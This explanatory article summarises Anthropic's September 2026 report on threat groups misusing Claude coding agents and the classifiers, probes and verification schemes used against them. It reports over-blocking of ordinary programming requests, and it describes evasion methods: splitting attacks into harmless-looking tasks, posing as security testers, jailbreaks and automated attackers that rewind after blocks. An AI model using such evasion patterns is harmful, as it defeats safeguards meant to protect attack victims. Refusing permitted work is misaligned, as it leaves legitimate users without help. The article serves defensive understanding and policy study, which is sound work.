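# How Anthropic detected and disrupted cyber operations run with Claude: the September 2026 report

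## The September 2026 report and what it covers

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text and computer code. On 10 September 2026 it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report on people who had used Claude for hacking, espionage and other harm, and on what the company had done to stop them. The report is 154 pages long, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*.

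Anthropic published the report in September 2026, but it disrupted the operations between December 2025 and August 2026, so some had ended months before the public read about them. The report's introduction calls this period eight months and its chapter on hacking calls it six, though both give the same start and end dates. One campaign was already partly public, because Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), published in July, describes attacks on hotel Wi-Fi networks that Anthropic connects with one of its cases.

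The report covers seven areas of harm. It starts with cyber operations, or hacking. It then describes nine cases of influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion, and surveillance by states and commercial vendors. Six cases involve conventional weapons and five involve biology. The fraud chapter covers a network of fake dating apps. The last chapter covers illicit distillation, in which a rival laboratory secretly trains its own model on Claude's answers.

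Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigated the cases. Jacob Klein leads the team, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The team uses the term "threat actor" for a person or group that carries out or prepares malicious activity. It labels each actor it has seen abusing AI with the letters GTG, for Generative Threat Group, and a number. It also tries to estimate "uplift", which is how much AI adds to the speed, scale or depth of what an actor achieves. When Anthropic writes that it disrupted an operation, it mainly means that it banned the accounts behind it. Anthropic says it also strengthened its safeguards in each case and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other companies.

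### Coding agents, accounts and keys

Most of the hacking cases involve Claude working as a coding agent, a language model that runs commands, edits files and uses other software to finish a task. The user states a goal, and a program on the user's machine sends it to the model along with a list of available tools. The model replies with a command, the program runs it and sends back the output, and the model uses that output to choose the next command. This repeats until the task is done or a person steps in. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such agents as chaining tasks together and making decisions with only occasional human input.

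Scaffolding is the code, instructions, memory files and tools around a model that let it carry out many steps in sequence. It can split a large job among several copies of the model, keep notes from one day to the next, and start work on a schedule without anyone present. Programmers use scaffolding for ordinary software projects, but attackers can also use it to target many victims at once.

People use Claude in three main ways. They can chat with it on a website or in an app. They can use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which works with the files and programs on the user's computer. Or they can write software that sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). Companies that build Claude into their products generally use the API, as do people who build their own agents.

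Each route goes through an account, the registered identity under which Anthropic serves and bills a customer. Software that uses the API identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that gives it access to a model, and Anthropic bills the key's owner for the use. Anyone who copies the key can use it, so a thief's requests reach Anthropic under a legitimate customer's name, and that customer pays for them. This matters for detection because Anthropic bans accounts, and the account may belong to the victim.

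Anthropic sees only part of what an attacker does. It can see the requests sent to Claude, including any command output the agent sends back, and Claude's replies, but not work the attacker does by hand or with another company's model.

### The reports of 2025

Anthropic had published three earlier reports of this kind. The first, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), has "March 2025" in its title but is dated 23 April. Its main case was a commercial service that used Claude to decide when more than a hundred fake social media accounts should like, share or comment on posts. The hacking cases were modest. One actor improved a tool for collecting leaked passwords to security cameras, and a novice built malware beyond their own skill. Anthropic had not confirmed that either of them used the result.

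By August 2025, Claude was carrying out more of the attacks itself. The main case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) is a criminal who used Claude Code to steal personal data in a campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a classifier (an automated screening tool) for that kind of activity.

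The November 2025 report covered a single espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

Anthropic labelled that group GTG-1002. The September 2026 report mentions a previously reported GTG-10002, which is apparently the same group with an extra zero in its number. Anthropic claims in the report that GTG-1002's methods have since spread to every type of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This is partly because anyone can now download ready-made scaffolding for attacks.

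### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide an intrusion into a sequence of stages, often called the "kill chain". For finer distinctions, they use MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' tactics and techniques. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) maps real attacks that used AI onto this database.

An attacker first picks a target and does reconnaissance, listing the organisation's websites, servers and login pages and looking for weak ones. The attacker then gains initial access, for example through an unrepaired flaw, a stolen password, or a phishing message that tricks an employee into granting access. Once inside, the attacker collects more credentials, such as passwords, keys and the tokens that keep a user logged in, and uses them to move from one machine to the next (lateral movement). Many attackers also create a hidden way back in, so that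 a changed password does not shut them out. They then search for valuable data and copy it out of the network (exfiltration). A criminal may then demand money for the data, while a spy passes it to analysts.

The full version of Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), illustrates how a coding agent changes the division of labour along this chain. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and, after approval, getting in and exploring the internal systems. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, while the human spent five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical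 work over the whole campaign.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

A single stage of an attack can look innocent by itself. Companies hire security testers to scan their networks and try exploiting flaws, and the GTG-1002 operators told Claude that they worked for security testing firms. Their scaffolding also split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which Anthropic says "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". To recognise such an operation, an observer has to see several of its steps together or know something about the person behind them.

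### The six groups in the cyber chapter

The cyber chapter of the September 2026 report starts with trends, then covers the case studies, and ends with a list of "skills", reusable instruction files the actors wrote for their agents. Six groups have a GTG number and their own case study, though GTG-50021 gets only a short passage in a discussion of stolen access to AI.

| Group | Who they were, in Anthropic's assessment | Whom they targeted |
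|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Suspected Russian state espionage operators, consistent with the group known as Midnight Blizzard | Government, military and diplomatic bodies, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and drone manufacturers |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking espionage operators, probably based in Changsha | Roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions |
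| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion | Software providers and their customers, an airline, an energy company and others with data to sell or ransom |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking actor out for money | Hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, then about thirty AI companies |
| GTG-50021 | A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold fake discount access to Claude | Its own customers, whose Anthropic credentials it stole |
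| GTG-50029 | A lone French-speaking hacktivist, that is, a hacker with a political motive | European political parties, media, think-tanks and their software suppliers |

An outside investigation supports the identification of GTG-20006. Microsoft attributes the hotel Wi-Fi campaign to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Anthropic cites nothing comparable in the cyber chapter for the other five, so readers mostly have to take its word for who they were. Press accounts have also simplified some of the identifications. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) at one point credits the GTG-10007 work on software flaws to "two Chinese undergraduates", whereas Anthropic identified two students among a larger number of operators.

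Anthropic draws two general claims from these cases. The first is that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state services and individuals, so investigators can no longer infer much about who is behind an attack from its sophistication. The range of people in the table fits that claim. But Anthropic gives no measured baseline of what the same people could do without Claude, and its statement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is an expert judgement. Anthropic also writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. This is in slight tension with its own account of GTG-50029, which usually got in through a previously undocumented flaw, but the broader point that most of the methods were familiar and had become easier to use still holds.

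Anthropic's second claim is that AI executed or orchestrated the attack in a majority of the operations, while humans chose the targets and reviewed the results. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) described these humans as overseers. Anthropic also cautions that autonomy and harm are different things, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

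### Which models the actors used

All the cyber cases involved models from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines, which range from smaller, cheaper models to larger ones. Its two more capable lines are Fable, its top model for general use, and Mythos, which it does not offer to the general public. Anthropic says that it found no malicious cyber activity on either, and that safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks.

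The report describes one exception across all seven areas, a case of illicit distillation. This is presumably the attempt by the Chinese company Zhipu to extract Fable's cyber skills. Zhipu's staff gave up the attempt and turned to models they judged less well guarded.

That episode is some evidence that the safeguards deter people. The absence of hacking cases is weaker evidence, because attackers had less opportunity to misuse these models. Fable 5 launched only in 2026, and most people have never had access to Mythos. The finding of "no malicious activity" is also only as reliable as the search was thorough.

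### The missing first signal

It is hard to judge how thorough the search was, because Anthropic doesn't say in the text of the cyber chapter what first exposed any of the groups, whether a blocked request, an odd pattern of use, a complaint from the owner of a stolen key, or a call from another company. Anthropic describes at length what the groups did, and more briefly how it responded. It banned accounts linked to GTG-10007 and added monitoring to catch related activity. It also banned the ShinyHunters affiliates' accounts and worked with authorities, industry partners and victims. For the other four groups, it says little more than that it disrupted the activity in each case. According to their captions, the chapter's tables and figures cover the attackers' network addresses, domains and workflows, which help other defenders recognise the same attackers but don't explain how Anthropic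 found them.

Other chapters give more detail about how Anthropic detected the activity. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to one in Kenya. In one of the biology cases, the first sign came in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. But many of the explanations in these chapters mention only "internal detections" or "internal investigations". Anthropic does not explain why the cyber chapter gives less detail. One plausible reason is that publishing what triggered an investigation would show future attackers what to avoid.

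Microsoft's account of GTG-20006 also leaves unclear whether Microsoft, Anthropic or OpenAI noticed the group first. Microsoft dates the group's AI-assisted operations back to February 2026 and says it saw the attacks on hotel Wi-Fi and similar networks in early May. It thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation.

Readers therefore have to piece together the detection process from Anthropic's other documents, including the 2025 reports, which describe parts of it. Anthropic wrote that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection in the November case, which suggests that volume or persistence gave the group away rather than any single request. In the March report, Anthropic lists among its methods classifiers that examine requests and replies, and two techniques for finding patterns in large numbers of conversations, Clio and hierarchical summarisation.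 It describes its intelligence work as a safety net for harms that its standard detection misses.

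## Blocking a harmful request as it is made

Software checks each request as it arrives, before the slower search for patterns across an account begins. On Anthropic's best-protected models, a harmful request can fail at three points. The model may refuse. A probe, a small detector, may find signs of hacking in the model's internal activity. A classifier, a separate AI system, may then confirm the finding and stop the reply.

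Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June, explains how these parts fit together. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, some of which are lifted in Mythos 5.

### Refusal by the model itself

Anthropic trains Claude to decline harmful requests. It tested how well this training works in a coding agent by giving several models 61 malicious requests in Claude Code, such as writing malware or software that secretly monitors someone. It also gave them 61 sensitive but permitted requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and ran each request ten times. No classifier was used, so the test measured the models' own behaviour.

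Mythos 5 refused 90 per cent of the malicious requests and Opus 4.8 refused 95 per cent. Sonnet 4.6, an older model from a cheaper line, refused only 77 per cent. All three helped with well over 90 per cent of the permitted requests.

Claude's training makes it refuse most open requests for malware, but an attacker whose request fails can reword it and try again. Whether Claude refuses also depends on how the user describes the situation, and the GTG-1002 operators described themselves as security testers. After an AI researcher publicised a way of getting Fable 5 to answer requests it would normally refuse, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that nearly all language models have this weakness. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic's strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, so they keep working after a user has persuaded the model to comply.

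### How the probe and the classifier work

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce a reply, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small formula that turns these numbers into an estimate of whether the exchange is harmful. Running a probe takes very little extra computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

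Anthropic modelled its cyber safeguards on a system it had built against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe that system in detail. In its simplest form, their probe calculates the probability of harm at each token as

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at that token, W is a list with one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers train the probe on many exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, adjusting W and b until the formula separates the two groups as well as it can.

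Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token as the model writes, and a harmful exchange often begins with harmless sentences. The researchers therefore changed the training to give the most weight to the tokens most relevant to the label, so that the probe could score a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over a run of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word couldn't cause a whole conversation to be flagged as harmful.

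The probe screens all traffic but doesn't block anything by itself. It passes suspicious exchanges to the classifier, a language model trained for the purpose, and the system combines the results of both. This saves money because the expensive classifier examines only a fraction of the traffic. It also makes frequent false alarms from the probe acceptable. In an earlier version, which used a small language model instead of the probe, about 10 per cent of traffic went on to the second stage.

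When Cunningham and colleagues ran the finished system on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, compared with the 0.38 per cent its predecessor had refused.

The classifier examines the request and the reply together, and keeps checking as the model writes. Anthropic's previous system used separate classifiers for requests and replies. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in a kind of code that made sense only alongside the request. In a competition, human attackers found 13 serious weaknesses with 695,000 queries to the old system, and 2 with 226,000 queries to a system that examined requests and replies together. That is about half as many per query, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

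This kind of evasion also makes the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its score fell to 49 per cent under one such attack and 32 per cent under another.

For the cyber version, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges, added variations that imitate likely evasion attempts, and then added attacks from its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks by agents, which it regards as the route to widespread abuse.

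The system card includes results from ExploitBench, a test in which a model has to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, or steps of the agent's work. Nobody was trying to hide the purpose of these tasks, so the delay suggests that the system often reacts more to what has built up over a conversation than to the opening instruction. 10a Labs, a company that spent about 20 hours attacking the safeguards, similarly found that the classifiers recognized the wider pattern of an operation once enough pieces of it had appeared together.

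### What happens after a flag

What happens next depends on how the user reached the model. On Claude's website and in its apps, the request goes automatically to the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 launched, and the user gets a notice about the switch. By default, software that uses the API gets only an error with the category of the refusal. Developers can choose to have a weaker model answer instead.

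A flagged user in the app may therefore still get help, within the limits of Opus 4.8's own refusals and blocks. Anthropic says Fable 5 adds nothing to what an attacker could already do with Opus 4.8. The fallback withholds much of Fable 5's skill at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) but little of its skill at finding flaws. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the blocks, wrote a working exploit in 88 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for Opus 4.8. When the task was to reproduce a known flaw from a short description, Mythos 5 scored 84 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 78 per cent.

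### Four categories of security work

Much computer security work is "dual use", meaning that it serves both attackers and defenders, so Anthropic doesn't try to block the whole subject. After Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list that sorts security work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or improving malware, avoiding detection by security products, copying stolen data out of its owner's systems, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
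| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), writing exploits, moving from machine to machine inside a network, finding flaws that other available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, research on the dark web, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow in principle, but block a large share as a precaution |
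| Benign use | Secure programming, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an attack, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some techniques in the prohibited category, including ways of avoiding detection, but it bans them because they help attackers much more. In the high-risk category, whether work is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. The scheme doesn't cover ordinary fraud or cheating in games. Anthropic handles some excluded topics with other classifiers and doesn't treat others as harmful.

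Opus and Sonnet models have a narrower set of blocks, which cover prohibited uses and high-risk dual uses, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Security professionals can apply to the Cyber Verification Program (CVP) to have the blocks on high-risk dual uses lifted, but the blocks on prohibited uses remain.

### The safety margin

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and its developers choose how high the score must be before the system blocks the exchange. Lowering that threshold catches more attackers but also blocks more harmless work. No threshold can stop every attacker and allow all harmless work, because some harmless security work looks just like the harmful kind. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developers need a better classifier.

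Cunningham and colleagues used different data to set the two thresholds in the two-stage version of their weapons system. They set the first low enough to flag the vast majority of attack examples from Anthropic's own tests. They set the second so that the classifier on its own would flag 0.1 per cent of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold for blocking cyber requests low enough to block some that are probably harmless. It calls this the "safety margin". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch.

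The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or arranging requests to get past the safeguards. A weak jailbreak may only unlock work inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. A more serious one unlocks a particular harmful task. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all harmful tasks.

This margin means that some legitimate requests are blocked by mistake. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the share of ordinary queries that set off Fable 5's safeguards at about 5 per cent. That figure includes biology and AI development as well as security, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 per cent for the weapons system, but the roughly hundredfold gap gives a sense of how much more the new blocks cover.

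Anthropic can also change, after launch, which requests a classifier blocks. For example, it updated Fable 5's biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes.

### Four tasks from the September cases

Of four tasks like those in the September report, a check on requests could detect only one, rebuilding malware, fairly reliably without information about who is asking.

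GTG-20006, the suspected Russian espionage group, used agents to modify and rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic's list prohibits this both as improving malware and as avoiding detection, even for members of the CVP. A request for this work also tends to contain evidence of misuse, because the model needs the malware's code and some indication of what the security product caught. But an operator can divide the job into small edits, and a single edit may look like ordinary programming.

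Searching for software flaws, which the Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 worked on, is harder to classify. If the target is the software in a network appliance such as a firewall, a classifier can detect that someone is looking for flaws, but the manufacturer's own engineers would send much the same request. Under Anthropic's scheme, the search is high-risk if it would turn up flaws that other available models can't easily find, and low-risk otherwise. This rule is hard to apply when the request is made, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

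Anthropic's later models use a simpler test based on the form of the software. They allow searches for flaws in source code, the version that programmers write and read. Opus 5's safeguards still block these searches in compiled programs, the version that machines run, because attackers are more likely to be working from those. Manufacturers often ship appliances with only the compiled version, so this rule would block many outsiders, including independent researchers who want to report the flaws they find. It would miss attackers who work on open-source software or have obtained the source code.

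Mapping exposed servers is low-risk dual use. According to Anthropic, GTG-20006 scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. Companies run the same kind of scan to find out which of their own machines are visible from the internet. The list of targets is a clue, since few people have a good reason to scan so many ministries and agencies at once. But a contractor working for the Ukrainian government might have one, and if an agent scans one organisation per conversation, no single conversation will contain the full list.

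The group also used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Copying data out of a victim's network is prohibited. Sorting it afterwards is harder to recognise as harmful, because the request may only be to order a folder of emails by sender and subject, which is a common office task. If the theft and the sorting happen in one conversation, the classifier has the context it needs. If the sorting starts in a new conversation, with files on the attacker's own computer, only the contents of the files could show that they were stolen, and a lawyer or an investigator might have similar files for legitimate reasons.

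This is one reason Anthropic combines the blocks with offline monitoring, the review of stored activity after the fact.

### Which models had the blocks, and when

Anthropic began automatically blocking some cyber requests partway through the period of the September cases. It released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and the announcement described it as the first model on which the company was testing new safeguards that detect and block prohibited and high-risk cyber requests. Anthropic wanted experience with these safeguards on a less capable model before it gave the public a model as strong as Mythos. While training Opus 4.7, it also experimented with reducing the model's hacking skills.

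Fable 5 followed on 9 June with the larger safety margin. Three days later, after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of its safeguards, the US government placed export controls on the model and Anthropic suspended it for all users. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with an additional classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

Anthropic relaxed one rule in two later releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the same safeguards as those for Fable 5, except that anyone may search source code for flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 makes the same exception.

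| Release | Model | Automatic cyber blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | None |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | Prohibited and high-risk requests |
| By early June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Present by default, but weaker than Fable 5's in Anthropic's tests |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 | The same two categories, plus a large safety margin |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | As on Fable 5, but with flaw-finding in source code allowed |
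| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | The same exception; stricter than Opus 5, with fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch |

The cases in the September report begin in December 2025, and for roughly the first half of the period they cover, Anthropic had not yet released a model with the new blocks. GTG-20006 was already using AI in February, two months before Opus 4.7 came out. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 after the period ended.

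The June system card notes that Opus 4.6, an older model, has no blocking cyber safeguards. The conduct of one group in the September report, described below, indicates that people could still use it after Fable 5's launch. It is less clear which smaller models have safeguards that block requests. Anthropic's help page on the blocks refers to Opus and Sonnet without listing versions, and it doesn't apply to Haiku. The September cases involved Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

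Anthropic's summary of the cyber cases names the model lines but not the versions, so a reader can't tell how often attackers got past a block and how often no block was in place.

### How well the blocks held in tests

Tests give more direct evidence. Anthropic wrote a series of offensive tasks, including exploiting flaws, building ransomware and breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that a model at the level of Opus 4.6 or 4.7 could usually complete, so a failure would suggest that the safeguards had stopped the model rather than that it lacked the skill.

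It then built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. The attacker tried to get a target model to carry out one of the shorter tasks. It had up to 400 turns, and when it was blocked it could go back to an earlier point or start again. This let it break a task into harmless-looking pieces, as a real attacker might.

SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that the attacker succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8. The attacker completed 73 per cent of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and most of them against Opus 4.6, which had no blocks.

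Fable 5's result is a large improvement, but most of the tasks in the test were simple. Some only involved encrypting files on a remote server, which administrators also do. Anthropic reported no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks at launch.

The figures for Opus matter more for the September cases, because the attackers used Opus, not Fable. An automated attacker that kept trying still succeeded more than half the time against Opus 4.7 and 4.8 with their default blocks. The test may exaggerate the danger in one respect, since nobody banned the attacker's account, however often its requests were blocked.

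Outsiders also tried to break the safeguards, mostly on a version of Opus 4.8 with protections very similar to Fable 5's. In a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan, participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and completed only two tasks, both among the simpler ones. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. But unlike real attackers, participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

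Specialists with more freedom got further. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole operation. They were still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. The firm Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting a method it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards, and then got the protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

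Another partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. This result is compatible with the institute's quick success, because known jailbreaks are easier to block than one an expert has just devised.

Together, the tests suggest that the safeguards make misuse take more time and resources, but that people with enough skill and time can get past parts of them. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks described such protections to SC Media as "speed bumps rather than barricades". Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and plans to update them quickly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak.

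Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 to rate how serious a jailbreak is. The rating depends on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The rating can also change over time. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, since every scanner detects that flaw.

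### Moving to a less protected model

An attacker blocked on one model may switch to another, as Zhipu's staff did. After giving up on Fable, they moved to Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model. They were right that Opus 4.6 was less well guarded, because it had no automatic cyber blocks.

Zhipu's staff, though, were collecting material to train a model, not breaking into networks. The move to Opus hurt that work because Opus is worse than the best model at writing exploits, so its output gave them poorer examples to train on.

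The hackers in the other cases would have been hindered less by using a weaker model, since their mostly familiar methods didn't require the best one. Anthropic could partly prevent this by adding blocks to its older models or withdrawing them, but it doesn't control what other companies offer. Anthropic checked the flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5 and established that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find them too.

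## Telling attackers from security professionals

The blocks on Claude respond to the content of a conversation, which often isn't enough to show whether a request is legitimate. Suppose a bank hires a tester to find out whether an intruder could get in through its remote-access server. The tester asks Claude to write an exploit for a flaw in the server's software. A criminal who wants to rob the bank needs the same exploit and may ask for it in the same words, though only the tester has the bank's permission to use it.

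Security professionals call permission to attack a system "authorisation". It usually takes the form of a contract that lists the systems the tester may attack, the dates and the methods. The tester can describe the contract to Claude or paste it in, but an attacker can do the same with an invented one, and Claude has no way to contact the client and check. The GTG-1002 operators told Claude that they worked for security testing firms. Treating users as suspicious because they don't say who they are wouldn't help much, since honest programmers rarely explain this before they ask a question.

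Anthropic therefore looks at the person as well as the request. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it blocks most security work on the models it offers to everyone and lifts some of the blocks for people whose identity and work it has checked.

### The cost of strict blocking

Programmers ran into the blocks as soon as Anthropic introduced them with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code about new settings for Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Claude Code rejected the request as a breach of Anthropic's usage policy. Helton does work for red teams, which imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences, but this question was about an everyday programming tool.

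SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports more than 30 such complaints about Claude Code that month. Some users said Claude had refused prompts in Russian or exercises from security courses. On the forum of Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude, a user reported in *Claude opus 4.7* (2026) that even a request to change a setting from true to false had been blocked.

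Thirty complaints are few for such a widely used product, and they don't show how often the blocks were mistaken. A reply from Cursor's staff is better evidence because they deal with many customers. In the thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, they confirmed "a lot of false positives on legit code", meaning harmless requests that a classifier treats as harmful, and suggested switching to another model.

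Researchers criticized Fable 5's larger safety margin. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objected to how sensitive the filters were. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the trouble outside evaluators had measuring what the model could do. Flagged prompts either got no answer or went to Opus 4.8, and in Claude Code the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

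### How often the classifiers intervene

More than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback to another model, according to an Anthropic figure quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The figure covers the filters for biology, chemistry and distillation as well as those for hacking.

The rates in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 look very different. Anthropic ran the model five times on each of the 74 difficult tasks in FrontierBench, which emphasizes science and engineering, such as physics simulation and computational biology. Opus 4.8 took over whenever a classifier flagged a call. Anthropic also ran Fable 5 on the same tasks.

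| What Anthropic counted | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in public use with a fallback | Under 5% | – |
| FrontierBench trials with a flagged call | 26% | 4% |
| FrontierBench calls flagged | 42% | 5% |

These rates have different denominators. A session is a user's whole conversation, a trial is one complete attempt at a task, and a call is a single exchange between the agent's program and the model. One trial can contain many calls. In ten sessions of 100 calls each, a classifier that flags one call per session affects every session but only 1 per cent of calls. If it instead flags every call in one session and none in the others, both rates are 10 per cent. The blogger thezvi's figure of about 5 per cent of queries is probably Anthropic's figure for sessions, wrongly applied to queries.

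On FrontierBench, Fable 5's flags were concentrated in long trials. The classifiers flagged 42 per cent of calls, all within 26 per cent of trials, so the flagged trials must have been at least 1.6 times as long as the average trial. One likely reason is that an agent resends the earlier conversation with each call, so material that triggered one flag can trigger another at the next step.

The tasks also differed. Public sessions include everyday work, such as drafting letters and planning holidays, that is unlikely to trigger a cyber classifier, while FrontierBench consists entirely of hard technical tasks. Some of these are in biology, where Fable 5's filters were stricter than Opus 5's, so the fall from 42 to 5 per cent doesn't reflect changes to the cyber classifiers alone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* estimates that the cyber classifiers intervene about 85 per cent less often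 on Opus 5 than on Fable 5.

A false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifiers flag, and none of these figures strictly measures that. The session figure also includes any attackers the classifiers rightly stopped. FrontierBench comes closer, because its tasks are ordinary technical work and nearly every flag was probably unnecessary. The flags may also have lowered Fable 5's score, because flagged calls went to another model that earned only 18.7 per cent of the available marks when tested alone. Fable 5 earned 33.7 per cent, while Opus 5, which costs half as much, earned 44.4 per cent.

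Some users are also blocked far more often than others, which an average over all users doesn't show. Someone who builds online shops may never see a block. In the Cursor forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software reported that most prompts to Opus 4.8 were blocked.

### How the Cyber Verification Program works

Anthropic launched the CVP alongside Opus 4.7, at first with a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. Project Glasswing, a separate scheme, gave Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software. *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. That number gives some idea of what defenders lose without such models. On 6 October, after all the cases in the September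 report had ended, Anthropic merged the two schemes into a new CVP with three tiers.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules as of December. An applicant needs a paid account or one through a cloud provider. An organisation sends a single application, through an owner or administrator, with its legal name, address and registration number. An individual shows a passport or other official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. All applicants describe their security work and how they plan to use Claude.

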